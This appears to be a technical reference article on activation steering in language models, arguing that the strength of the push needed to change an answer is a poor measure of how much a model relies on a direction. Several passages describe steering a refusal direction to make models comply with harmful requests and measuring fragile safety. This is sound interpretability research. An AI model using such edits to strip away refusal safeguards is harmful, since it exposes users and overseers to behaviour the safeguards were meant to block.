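# Steering strength as evidence of what a language model relies on

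## Steering vectors and the claim that their size reveals reliance

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which its layers revise in turn. Researchers can edit those numbers while the model runs. The simplest such edit is activation steering, in which they add a fixed vector to the numbers and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists refusal, helpfulness and style among the behaviours that researchers have shifted this way. Some shifts need a larger vector than others. Some people take the need for a large vector as a sign that the model relies heavily on whatever the vector overrides, while others draw the same conclusion from a small one.

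### The residual stream and the directions in it

The running vector at each token position goes by the name of residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + g^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$, the activation, is the vector entering layer $\ell$, and $g^{(\ell)}$ is what the layer computes from the activations at this position and earlier ones. Layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, so a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer stays in the sum that later layers receive, unless a later layer's output cancels it.

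A direction in this space is a vector $\hat v$ of length one, and the dot product $h \cdot \hat v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along it. Researchers study directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode human-readable properties as directions, with distance along a direction representing the property's strength. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as properties that earlier work found to be encoded this way, and concludes that steering becomes unreliable where a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. A direction may therefore be the model's representation of a property, but this needs testing.

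The usual way to find a candidate is to subtract one average from another. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, wanted to know whether models settle on a yes or no before they write out any reasoning. They gave instruction-tuned models 500 training questions per task, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, sorted the recordings by the answer the model eventually gave, and computed

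$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the mean activations of the two groups. Whatever the groups share cancels. Whatever differs between them on average survives, and that includes accidental differences in wording or topic if the groups happen to have any. When researchers add such a vector to a model's activations, they call it a steering vector.

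Braun credits the term "activation engineering" to Turner and colleagues (2023) and "representation engineering" to Zou and colleagues (2023). Rimsky and colleagues (2024; some papers cite the first author as Panickssery) introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds a difference of means to the residual stream as the model generates text. Much of the later work on steering, including Cox's, uses some version of it.

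### Adding, removing and replacing

Steering proper adds a multiple of the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering tests what the model would do if its activation had more of a direction than the input gave it, or less when the steering coefficient $\alpha$ is negative. For instance, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a refusal vector with positive $\alpha$ to make a model refuse ordinary instructions and with negative $\alpha$ to make it comply with harmful ones. The override threshold $\alpha^*$ is the smallest strength that reverses the model's decision or changes its behaviour by a stated amount.

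Directional ablation takes away the component that the activation already has:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Setting the component to zero tests whether the output needs it. Ordinary activations may all lie well to one side of zero, so some researchers set the component to a reference value instead. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) subtracts $((h - \bar h_o)\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\bar h_o$ is the mean activation over neutral inputs.

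Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and overwrites the activation from one with the activation from the other:

$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x')$$

Replacing $h(x)$ with $h(x')$ shows what the output on $x$ would have been if this part of the computation had processed $x'$. A narrower version replaces only the component of $h(x)$ along $\hat v$.

In ablation and patching, activations the model produced determine the size of the edit, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it and can raise $\alpha$ until the edit is larger than any input would produce. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) therefore accept that a single direction controls a concept only if adding it induces the behaviour and ablating it suppresses the behaviour.

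### What reliance means

Reliance is how much the output on given inputs would change if the representation were absent or different, with everything else left as it was. Write $m(x)$ for some measure of the output on input $x$, say the probability of refusing. Then

$$R(x) = m(x) - m\big(x;\ do(h := \tilde h)\big)$$

where $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that the researcher sets the activation to $\tilde h$, a copy of $h$ without the representation, and lets the remaining layers run. The notation comes from the study of causation, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it to sort interpretability claims onto a ladder. The bottom rung holds claims that two things go together, the middle rung claims that changing one changes the other, and the top rung claims about what would have happened on this very input. Evidence from one rung does not license claims on the rung above.

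Joshi and colleagues regard most top-rung claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. The subtraction in $R(x)$ is easy, because a researcher can run the model twice on the same prompt, once with the edit and once without. But it is hard to know that $\tilde h$ lacks the representation and nothing else, as with every ablation.

Researchers often use two more easily measured properties as proxies for reliance. One is decodability, which means that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can recover a given piece of information. Cox and colleagues' direction $w$ meets this standard, predicting the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most of their tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model may carry information that its later layers don't use.

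The other is controllability, meaning that a push along the direction changes the output. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a Qwen model draws its answer from one of two documents. Without steering, it chose the second document in 51.5% of 200 cases. A push of $+3$ along the direction for source choice raised that to 74.7% of decided cases, a push of $-3$ lowered it to 32.2%, and a random direction of matched size left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The direction controls the choice, or at least biases it, but these results don't establish whether the model uses that direction to choose without steering.

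It is easy to see how a direction could control an output without the model relying on it. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes the possibility of a direction that steers the number of a verb, singular or plural, without distinguishing inputs by number at all. Some invented figures make the consequence plain. Suppose that a model refuses whenever

$$s = a + 5b + 0.1c$$

is above zero, where $a$ tracks how harmful the request looks, and $b$ and $c$ are zero on every prompt the model ever meets. A harmful request comes in with $a = 2$. To stop the refusal, a researcher must push $b$ down by 0.4, or $a$ by 2, or $c$ by 20. Now remove each in turn. Setting $b$ or $c$ to zero changes nothing, because they were zero already, while setting $a$ to zero ends the refusal. All the reliance sits on $a$, whose threshold falls between the other two.

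Researchers know that decoding a quantity from a model's activations proves little about whether the model uses it, so they usually turn to steering. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, says one has to show effects on outputs if "we wish to conclude that the model *uses* individual vector directions". *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) likewise offers steering as the test of whether a video generator uses a quantity that a probe can decode, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls steering "a causality test for probes". Steering is better evidence than decoding because it involves an intervention rather than just a correlation. But it shows that the model can be controlled through a direction, which is a weaker claim than that the model uses that direction. Inferring how much the model relies on the direction from the steering strength adds a second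 unsupported inference.

### One result, two readings

Cox and colleagues then steered with their yes/no direction. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added $\alpha w$ at every token the model generated, choosing the sign of $\alpha$ to oppose the answer and raising its size in steps of 2 up to 20. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than random vectors of equal length at right angles to $w$. The random vectors still flipped up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from blind guessing on a yes/no question. In a further test on a reasoning model, flip rates were low for both kinds of vector.

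The reasoning model's flip rate is consistent with two explanations. Perhaps the model relies on its early answer so heavily that a push of ordinary size cannot change it. Or perhaps it barely uses the early answer, because it works the question out in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and a push along a direction that few later computations use will do little. More generally, Cox and colleagues say that predicting the answer and influencing it are both necessary for $w$ to represent the model's early answer, but are not sufficient even together.

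The same paper shows, using text instead of vectors, that a model can be swayed by something it doesn't need. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. When they substituted a chain of thought containing a mistake, more than half the answers changed for every model on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though the models could do without the reasoning on that task.

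### Who reads it which way

Papers tend to imply that a larger push means greater reliance, through words like "robust", "resistant" and "influential", but they rarely state it as a premise. For example, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests from its successful steering of political leaning that certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) play "a disproportionately influential role" in encoding political perspective.

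The clearest example of the entrenchment reading is a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. It describes an attempt to make Google's Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl, using a vector built from the difference between "owl" and "hawk". Small models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. In the discussion below the post, the author suspects that larger models have stronger circuits for recalling facts, with more layers and more redundancy, which makes them "harder to override". The author acknowledges that this was a quick experiment with one simple method and a few questions. But if the explanation is right, the redundancy that makes a fact hard to override also means the model has almost no reliance on any single representation of it. If five circuits could each recall on their own that a caracara is a falcon, removing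 any one of them would change nothing.

Other explanations of resistance do not involve reliance. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also found larger models harder to steer, and suggests that the extra computation after the edit may overwhelm the vector's effect.

Cyberey and colleagues come close to stating the opposite reading, that a large response to a small push shows dependence. They audit models for bias in simulated decisions such as credit scoring. They remove explicit mentions of gender from an applicant's profile, set the activation to a neutral point along a gender direction, and then move it by amounts $\lambda$ between $-1$ and $1$. They scale this range to match the strength of gender signal that the model shows on ordinary text. They call the slope of the output against $\lambda$ the model's "average dependence" on gender,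 and a model passes the audit if the slope is near zero. For Llama 3.1 on credit scoring, changing the stated gender in the prompt moved predictions by less than 1%, while steering gave a 5% difference.

Scaling $\lambda$ to a natural range makes this a much better measure than a raw coefficient. Cyberey and colleagues also report a useful check. When prompts carry strong implicit cues of gender, the bias measured from text alone rises toward the steering estimate. The race results support the measure less well. For Saul-7B, a legal model asked to convict or acquit, steering toward the direction for Black speakers raised convictions, with a score of 19.66. A second race vector, from different data and a different layer, gave 4.62. Stating the speaker's race in the prompt gave $-14.70$, meaning fewer convictions for Black speakers. Cyberey and colleagues treat the reversal as evidence against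 prompt-based audits, which may be fair, but it also means that the slope does not predict what this model does when the prompt states the speaker's race.

*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) computes a measure similar to that slope, the loss of safety per unit of push on the activations, and names it the Latent Vulnerability Score. A high score signals fragile safety. So one paper treats a strong response to a small push as dependence, and the other treats it as weakness. Both can be right, because a behaviour that depends on a single direction can be fragile for that reason. But a firm behaviour is not evidence that the model relies heavily on the direction being pushed, since firmness is a property of the behaviour as a whole and dependence is a relation between the output and one direction.

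Resistance to steering can even count as evidence against reliance on the steered direction. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), reasoning models partly resisted being steered out of refusing as long as their chain of thought stayed fixed, and the authors concluded that refusal did not rest on the refusal direction alone. They also measured what the written reasoning contributes on its own. They let the model write a new, compliant chain of thought under steering, then supplied that text without steering.

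Researchers can also measure the threshold without claiming anything about reliance. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define $\alpha^*$ as the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, and treat it as a measure of how much steering is needed to control the model. Their directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. Features with many near neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients (a rank correlation of $-0.546$ in the strongest case, and weaker elsewhere). The paper explains this by proposing that a push along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, which add to the effect if they promote refusal too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as an addition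 to the log odds between two behaviours, so the push needed to switch a model from one to the other also depends on the odds before steering.

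## What the strength needed to change an answer measures

In a simple model of a single decision, the override threshold depends on how much of the representation the activation contains, how strongly the output responds to that representation, and what else supports the answer, so thresholds are hard to interpret. The derivation and worked cases are original to this reference and assume that the output changes linearly with steering strength, which is reasonable for small strengths but often wrong for large ones.

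### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a language model is about to refuse a request, and its only alternative is to comply. Before it produces a token, the model gives every candidate token a score called a logit. Let the decision margin $M$ be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. The model refuses when $M$ is positive.

Take a direction $\hat v$ that favours refusal. The activation lies some distance $p$ along it, the natural projection, measured for now from zero. Each unit of movement along $\hat v$ changes the margin by $s$, the sensitivity, which is positive here. Everything else that supports refusing goes into a single number $o$, including the other directions in the activation and any standing preference for one answer. If the rest of the evidence favours complying, $o$ is negative. The margin is then

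$$M = ps + o$$

A researcher who steers against refusal with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation from $p$ to $p - \alpha$, and the margin becomes

$$M(\alpha) = (p - \alpha)s + o = M - \alpha s$$

The model switches to complying when this reaches zero, which gives the threshold:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{M}{s} = p + \frac{o}{s}$$

Directional ablation sets the projection to zero instead. That takes $ps$ off the margin and leaves $o$. As a share of the original margin, the loss is

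$$\frac{ps}{M} = \frac{p}{\alpha^*}$$

$\alpha^*$ contains $p$, but it also contains $o/s$, which can be large even when the activation has no component along the direction. The effect of ablation depends on how $p$ compares with $\alpha^*$. If the threshold $\alpha^*$ is smaller than the natural projection $p$, the share $p/\alpha^*$ is above one and ablation reverses the decision.

The straight-line assumption is common. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) approximate the steered logits as the unsteered logits plus $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The error grows with $\alpha^2$, so they expect it to be negligible only for small $\alpha$.

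Some researchers define the threshold by a fixed change in behaviour rather than a reversal. For a drop of $\delta$ in the margin, the threshold is $\delta/s$, which does not depend on $p$. Khan and colleagues' threshold, a ten-point rise in the refusal rate, is similar, although a rate also depends on how many prompts are near the boundary.

### Three cases

The figures below are invented. In each case a model refuses a request, and a researcher measures both the threshold and the effect of removal.

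| Case | $p$ | $s$ | $o$ | Margin $M$ | Threshold $\alpha^*$ | Margin after removal | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 1/3 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | −2 | 3 | 6 | −2 | 5/3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In case A, the direction supplies 2 of the 6 units of margin. The researcher needs a push of 30, three times the natural projection, to end the refusal, because most of the margin comes from other sources and the margin responds weakly to the direction. The model still refuses after the researcher ablates the direction.

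In case B, the rest of the evidence favours complying, and only the direction keeps the model refusing. A push of 6 is enough to end the refusal, and so is ablating the direction. If a high threshold is taken to mean entrenchment, the refusal looks five times more entrenched in A than in B, even though B is the case where the model can't refuse without the direction.

A small threshold does not show heavy reliance either. In case C the threshold is also 6, but the activation has no component along the direction, so removing that component changes nothing. The push changes the answer by adding a large negative component where there was none.

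Cases B and C have the same steered margin, $3 - 0.5\alpha$, so their thresholds and dose–response curves are identical, and steering along $\hat v$ can't tell them apart. The researcher also has to know where the unmodified activation lies along $\hat v$, which is easy to compute because $p$ is a dot product. In the linear model, ablation is the same edit as steering with $\alpha = p$, so the effect of removal is already on the curve, at $\alpha = 10$ for B and $\alpha = 0$ for C. The threshold is a different point on the same curve, and usually not the relevant one.

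The answer also depends on what counts as "absent". Suppose that in case C neutral prompts have a projection of $-6$ along the direction, rather than zero. Measured from there, $p$ is 6 and $o$ is 0, so replacing the projection with its neutral value removes the whole margin. Changing the reference point can therefore turn no reliance into total reliance while the threshold stays at 6, which is a good reason for papers to state the reference point they use.

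### When the intuitive reading works

The intuitive reading, that needing a harder push means the representation is more strongly present, is exactly right when $o = 0$, because then $\alpha^* = p$ and the direction accounts for the entire margin. In that case, if one prompt needs a push of 8 and another a push of 4, the first activation contains twice as much of the direction. The reading is also roughly right when $o/s$ is small compared with $p$.

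One argument for this reading is that researchers build steering vectors from prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, so the direction should carry most of what separates the two behaviours. This seems a fair reason to expect a large $ps$ on prompts like those. But the subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of prompts share, and those shared features may still support the answer on a particular prompt. To find out that $o$ is zero, the researcher has to remove the direction and see the margin fall to zero. That test already measures reliance, so the threshold adds little.

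A weaker version holds more often. For one model, one direction and a set of similar prompts, $s$ and $o$ may be nearly constant, in which case differences between thresholds equal differences in $p$. Thresholds can then rank prompts by how much of the direction they contain, though reading the projections directly takes less computation. Even then, the threshold doesn't give the size of the contribution. With $o = 0$ and $p = 10$, the threshold is 10 whether $s$ is 0.2 or 0.5, but removing the direction lowers the margin by 2 units in the first case and 5 in the second.

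### Evidence from real models

Other support for an answer does change the push that a model needs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes experiments that combined steering with examples in the prompt. The models answered yes/no questions about whether they would say certain things, and up to 128 earlier answers in the prompt matched a persona such as a psychopathic one. The authors fitted the log odds of a persona-matching answer with

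$$\log \text{odds} = a m + b + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $b$ is the model's starting preference, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from this formula correlated with held-out behaviour at 0.98. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for $m$ gives

$$m^* = -\frac{b + \gamma N^{\kappa}}{a}$$

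The persona is unlikely at first, so $b$ is negative, and each added example reduces the push needed. The vector and the model's response to it stay the same throughout. A researcher who compared a short prompt with a long one and treated the threshold as a property of the model's representation would be measuring prompt length instead. The experiment shows only that the threshold follows the total margin. It doesn't separate $p$ from $o$, because the examples may also move the activation along the steering direction.

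A similar problem arises without steering. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scored how much each action would help, with zero as the boundary between yes and no. They then fitted a curve to each model's rate of saying yes at different scores. The slope of the curve measures the model's sensitivity to the evidence, and the score at which the curve crosses one half shows how much evidence the model appears to need before it says yes.

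That crossing point has the same form as $M/s$. Dong and colleagues compared it with the two standard quantities of signal-detection theory, a statistical account of yes/no judgements: $d'$, which measures how well the model distinguishes good actions from bad, and $c$, which measures its bias against answering yes. The crossing point had a correlation of 0.999 with $c/d'$. Within several model families, it moved toward zero as the models grew. Dong and colleagues attribute part of this shift to larger models being better at distinguishing good actions from bad, rather than to a change in bias.

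They also found that three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B were mostly just biased toward the word "No". When they reworded the questions so that "No" meant going ahead, these models' apparent reluctance largely disappeared. Such a bias would be part of $o$ and would raise the push needed to get a "Yes", even though it has nothing to do with how the model represents tools or rooms.

At the other extreme, a direction can have a very high threshold because it barely affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the output, so steering has no effect. In the linear model, $s$ is close to zero for these concepts. As $s$ approaches zero with $o$ positive, $\alpha^*$ grows without limit and the contribution $ps$ goes to zero. Under the entrenchment reading, the model would rely most on these directions.

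A steering edit can also be far larger than anything the model produces by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked a Qwen model to change verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the last token of the prompt. They compared these edits with a repeated patch, which copied in the activations from a correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

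Steering at a single layer produced 54% of the yardstick's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct activations at that layer. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that typical length, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%. If the effect were proportional to vector length, it would have fallen to 0.7% and 3.2%, which matches the Qwen result but is about twice the Llama one. Copying in the real activation from the correct prompt at that layer also had almost no effect.

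Shih and colleagues chose these strengths to give a strong effect, so they don't show the smallest push that would change an answer. Still, the pushes that worked were tens of times larger than the natural change, as one would expect if the edited activation contributes little to the answer. The result covers only the last token, on one task and at one layer per model, so the models may well have relied on information held at earlier tokens or built up over several layers.

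### What a steering result identifies

Joshi and colleagues use steering as a case study of claims that go beyond their evidence. Suppose that adding $\alpha v$ to a model's activations reliably makes it more polite. The experiment identifies the following fact:

$$\Pr\big(y \mid do(h := h + \alpha v)\big) \text{ varies with } \alpha$$

The distribution of outputs changes with the strength of the push. Researchers often go on to claim that the model represents politeness or has a refusal variable, meaning that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable the model itself uses to produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that $v$ may mix several concepts, that other vectors may work equally well, and that the push may exploit a shortcut in the test data instead of the model's ordinary computation. They argue that steering identifies only a "control handle".

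In another case study, on activation patching, they add that intervening on a component can be sufficient to change an output even if the component isn't necessary for the behaviour. Case C is an example.

This sort of overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models label 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Readers could take 47% to 54% of them as stronger causal claims than the method supports, depending on how conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are coded. The labelling models agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

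To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that $v$ is a stable variable the model reuses. The vector should keep working on prompts unlike those it came from, and its effect should be confined to a narrow subspace. Ideally, changes to $v$ should also combine with the model's other computations as a causal account of the model predicts.

Shih and colleagues ran a test of that last kind. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation without changing the written text, and used the average difference between the two states to set the size of the edit. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of equal rank in other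 subspaces. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, which could not happen if the vector only pushed toward a fixed answer.

They also steered the same model in the usual way, which produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases. Judged by outputs alone, the steering was nearly as good as the edit. But it changed the activation more than twice as much as the edit did, and at most 13% of the change's energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace that the edit used. Later layers might still have converted this change into the right internal state, but its size is not a measure of how firmly the model held the original bit.

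Evidence of this kind would show that a direction carries a variable the model uses, but we still couldn't infer from the threshold how much the model relies on it. The direction in case A could pass all of these tests, and its threshold of 30 would still come mostly from the other support for refusing.

### Where the linear model breaks down

Real models respond linearly to steering only over a limited range. In the persona experiments, the effect was roughly linear for strengths between $-1$ and $1$ and then tapered off. The theoretical analysis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that some tokens become more likely and then less likely as strength increases. A threshold beyond the linear range can't be split neatly into $p$ and $o/s$.

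The sensitivity also varies from prompt to prompt, but researchers usually estimate it as an average. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) and Braun both use a score from Tan and colleagues (2024), who steer with a range of multipliers, record the mean difference in logits between the two answers, and take the slope of the best-fitting line. The slope separates how much a model responds to steering from which answer it favoured to begin with. But because it is an average, it can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the researcher intended. Braun counts these prompts separately and calls them anti-steerable. On such a prompt $s$ is negative, and no push in the usual direction will reverse the decision.

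Averages can mislead even when every prompt responds in the right direction. If two prompts both have a margin of 2, but sensitivities of 1 and 0.1, their thresholds are 2 and 20, which average 11. Dividing the average margin by the average sensitivity gives 3.6. Neither number describes either prompt well, and a paper that reports a single threshold for a set of prompts needs to say which one it calculated.

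The model also assumes that each concept has one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can never identify a unique direction. If $v_0$ is any vector with $J v_0 = 0$, then to a first approximation $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output at every strength. For a single decision margin on a single prompt, every vector at right angles to the margin's gradient meets this condition. The two steering vectors then have the same threshold, measured in multiples of each vector. But the natural activation may have different projections onto them, so removing one can change the margin far more than removing the other.

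The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Across five traits and two models, adding a random perpendicular vector of length one hardly changed the effect of steering. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar results, although in one case the angle between them was about 123 degrees (a cosine of $-0.54$). This might mean that many vectors control the trait equally well, but the results would look the same if neither vector had much effect.

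Finally, a concept may occupy several directions. Joshi and colleagues note that training probes on different datasets can yield different directions for the same concept, each a partial view of a larger subspace. Some of what the linear model counts as other support then comes from the concept itself. If the 4 units of $o$ in case A all lie along a second refusal direction, removing the first direction leaves the model refusing, and removing both brings the margin to zero. The refusal would then depend entirely on the concept, even though ablating the one direction the researcher had found would reduce the margin by only a third.

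## Measuring the strength: units, curves and controls

A report that a model needed a steering strength of 8 means little unless the reader knows the unit. Researchers use at least four units, and changing the unit can change how models rank. The strength needed, or threshold, also depends on the layer, the token positions, the strengths tested and the measure of success, so researchers have to settle all of these before they can compare thresholds.

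### Choosing a unit

The raw coefficient is $\alpha$ in $h + \alpha v$. It moves the activation a distance of $|\alpha|\,\|v\|$, so a coefficient of 2 moves it farther when the vector is longer. Raw coefficients are adequate for comparing prompts when the model, layer and vector stay the same. To compare vectors, researchers often divide each one by its length, which makes $|\alpha|$ the distance. But a distance of 40 may be large in one model and small in another.

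Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore express the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length, or residual norm:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat d$$

With $c = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation in any model. This relative measure suits transformers because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so the added vector's size relative to the activation matters more than its absolute size. But $c$ can be misleadingly small if a few huge coordinates make up most of the activation's length, because the added vector may still be large compared with the other coordinates.

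A third unit is the class-mean difference. If a difference-of-means vector keeps its original length, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average activation for one set of prompts to the average for the other. This unit is the most useful for questions about reliance because it compares the steering with a change that the model's own inputs produce.

It has a flaw, though, which Braun explains with a short piece of mathematics. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in activations for one training pair, so that $v$ is the mean of the $\Delta_i$. The length of an average can't exceed the average of the lengths, so

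$$\frac{\text{mean}\,\|\Delta_i\|}{\|v\|} \geq 1$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the differences point the same way. Where they disagree, they partly cancel and $v$ shrinks. For the most steerable of Braun's 36 behaviours this ratio was near 2, and for the least steerable it was above 4. So at $\alpha = 1$ the first group received a push about half as long as a typical individual difference, and the second group less than a quarter. Some of the apparent gap in steerability may just be a gap in dose.

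The last unit is the angle by which the edit rotates the activation. Suppose the activation has a component $p$ along $\hat v$ and a length $q$ at right angles to it. After a push of distance $\alpha$, its angle $\theta$ to the direction satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{q}{p + \alpha}$$

when $p + \alpha$ is positive. Each further unit of distance eventually rotates the activation less, while the activation keeps getting longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats these as two separate parts of the dose. Across seven models, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* attributes the concept mainly to the angle, but finds that the norm still affects how stable the steered model is.

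Some methods rotate the activation without changing its norm. They usually set a target alignment with the steering direction, so a single target can rotate different tokens by very different amounts. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a token whose activation is nearly perpendicular to the direction would have to rotate a long way to reach the target. The paper therefore scales the target by how strongly each token already aligns with the direction. Unrelated tokens then move less, but the reported setting no longer corresponds to one angle.

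Three invented models show how much the unit matters. In each, the activation starts at right angles to the steering vector, and the answer changes at a coefficient of 2.

| Model | Length of activation | Length of vector | Threshold in class-mean differences | Threshold as distance | Threshold as fraction of norm | Threshold as rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.4 | 22° |
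| B | 200 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.2 | 11° |
| C | 200 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 0.4 | 22° |

The models are equally resistant when steering strength is measured in class-mean differences. C is twice as resistant as the others when strength is measured by distance, and B is half as resistant as the others when it is measured as a fraction of the norm. All these answers are correct; they differ because the units differ. Dividing the natural projection by the threshold partly avoids this problem for reliance, because the ratio stays the same when the coefficient is rescaled. In the linear model, this ratio is the share of the margin that ablation removes.

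### Layer and position

The same coefficient can amount to a different steering strength at different layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of how often the model answers in the intended language and how relevant a judge model finds the answers. This mean is low whenever either measure is low, so answers in fluent French that ignore the question score badly.

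The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with difference-of-means vectors of length one, and needed only $\alpha = 1$ at early layers to score above 80%. A strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering badly damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones. The researchers suggest that later layers hold language information in a more modular form.

The experiment normalised the steering vector but not the activation. The residual stream typically grows longer with depth, since each layer adds to it, so a distance of 5 at layer 20 may be a smaller relative push than it would be at layer 2. A late edit also has fewer remaining layers through which to affect the output. The fivefold difference in strength therefore doesn't show that the model's language is five times more firmly fixed at layer 20.

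The benchmark also shows how much the threshold depends on the way researchers find the direction. Difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5% on average, while directions from trained probes scored 48.6%. The probe directions also needed higher strengths beyond layer 10, even though the probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 on. A researcher with only the probe direction might have concluded that the model's choice of language was hard to change.

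Steering strength also depends on token position. Some researchers steer every token of the prompt, some only the last one, and others every token that the model generates. Edits at several positions can combine, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the effective strength can depend on prompt length. Pinto (2026) checked this in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* by comparing a 44-token chat prompt with a 188-token prompt for a tool-using agent. In the agent prompt, the same coefficient moved activations 19.3% further in Llama-3.1-8B but 2.5% less far in Qwen2.5-7B.

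### An audit of seventeen models

Wu and colleagues tested how badly calibrated steering strength affects a scientific claim. They steered 17 open models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, toward concepts such as Paris, using difference-of-means vectors built from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences.

The first procedure was deliberately crude. It applied an unnormalised vector at one layer, with one coefficient, and measured the probability of a target word as the first token. Across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect of steering rose steadily with model size, which looked like an ability emerging with scale.

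But the models weren't getting the same dose, since the raw injection displaced between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. Such variation should produce noise rather than a steady rise, so the units alone can hardly explain the trend. The choice of layer also distorted comparisons. A concept passed the audit's test if its own direction favoured its words over those of a control concept, the control's direction reversed this preference, and random directions had no such effect. At one hand-picked layer and strength, the pass rates in order of model size were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

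Wu and colleagues then set strength as a fraction of the norm. They used some of their 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model, and measured the effect on the rest. The pass rates became 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Every model did best at the deepest of the three candidate layers, at about 0.8 of its depth.

For their main result, Wu and colleagues used a continuous measure, the rise in log-probability of the target words relative to the control words. It averaged 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 in the five models. The slope was $+0.31$ per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from $-0.11$ to $+0.73$. This trend is not significant, though they say the interval still allows a moderate rise.

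The interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling concepts and leaves out the chance differences between five separately trained models. A plain regression through the five averages, which is not part of the audit, gives nearly the same slope with an interval of about $-3.7$ to $+4.3$. Five models that vary this much are too few to show whether steerability grows with scale.

To find out which choice had created the trend, Wu and colleagues crossed the units (raw or normalised) with the layer and strength (fixed or the held-out choice), keeping the continuous measure throughout. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. The slope was $+0.22$ (from $-0.02$ to $+0.62$) with raw units and the fixed layer and strength, and $+0.31$ (from $-2.87$ to $+4.05$) with normalised units and the held-out choice.

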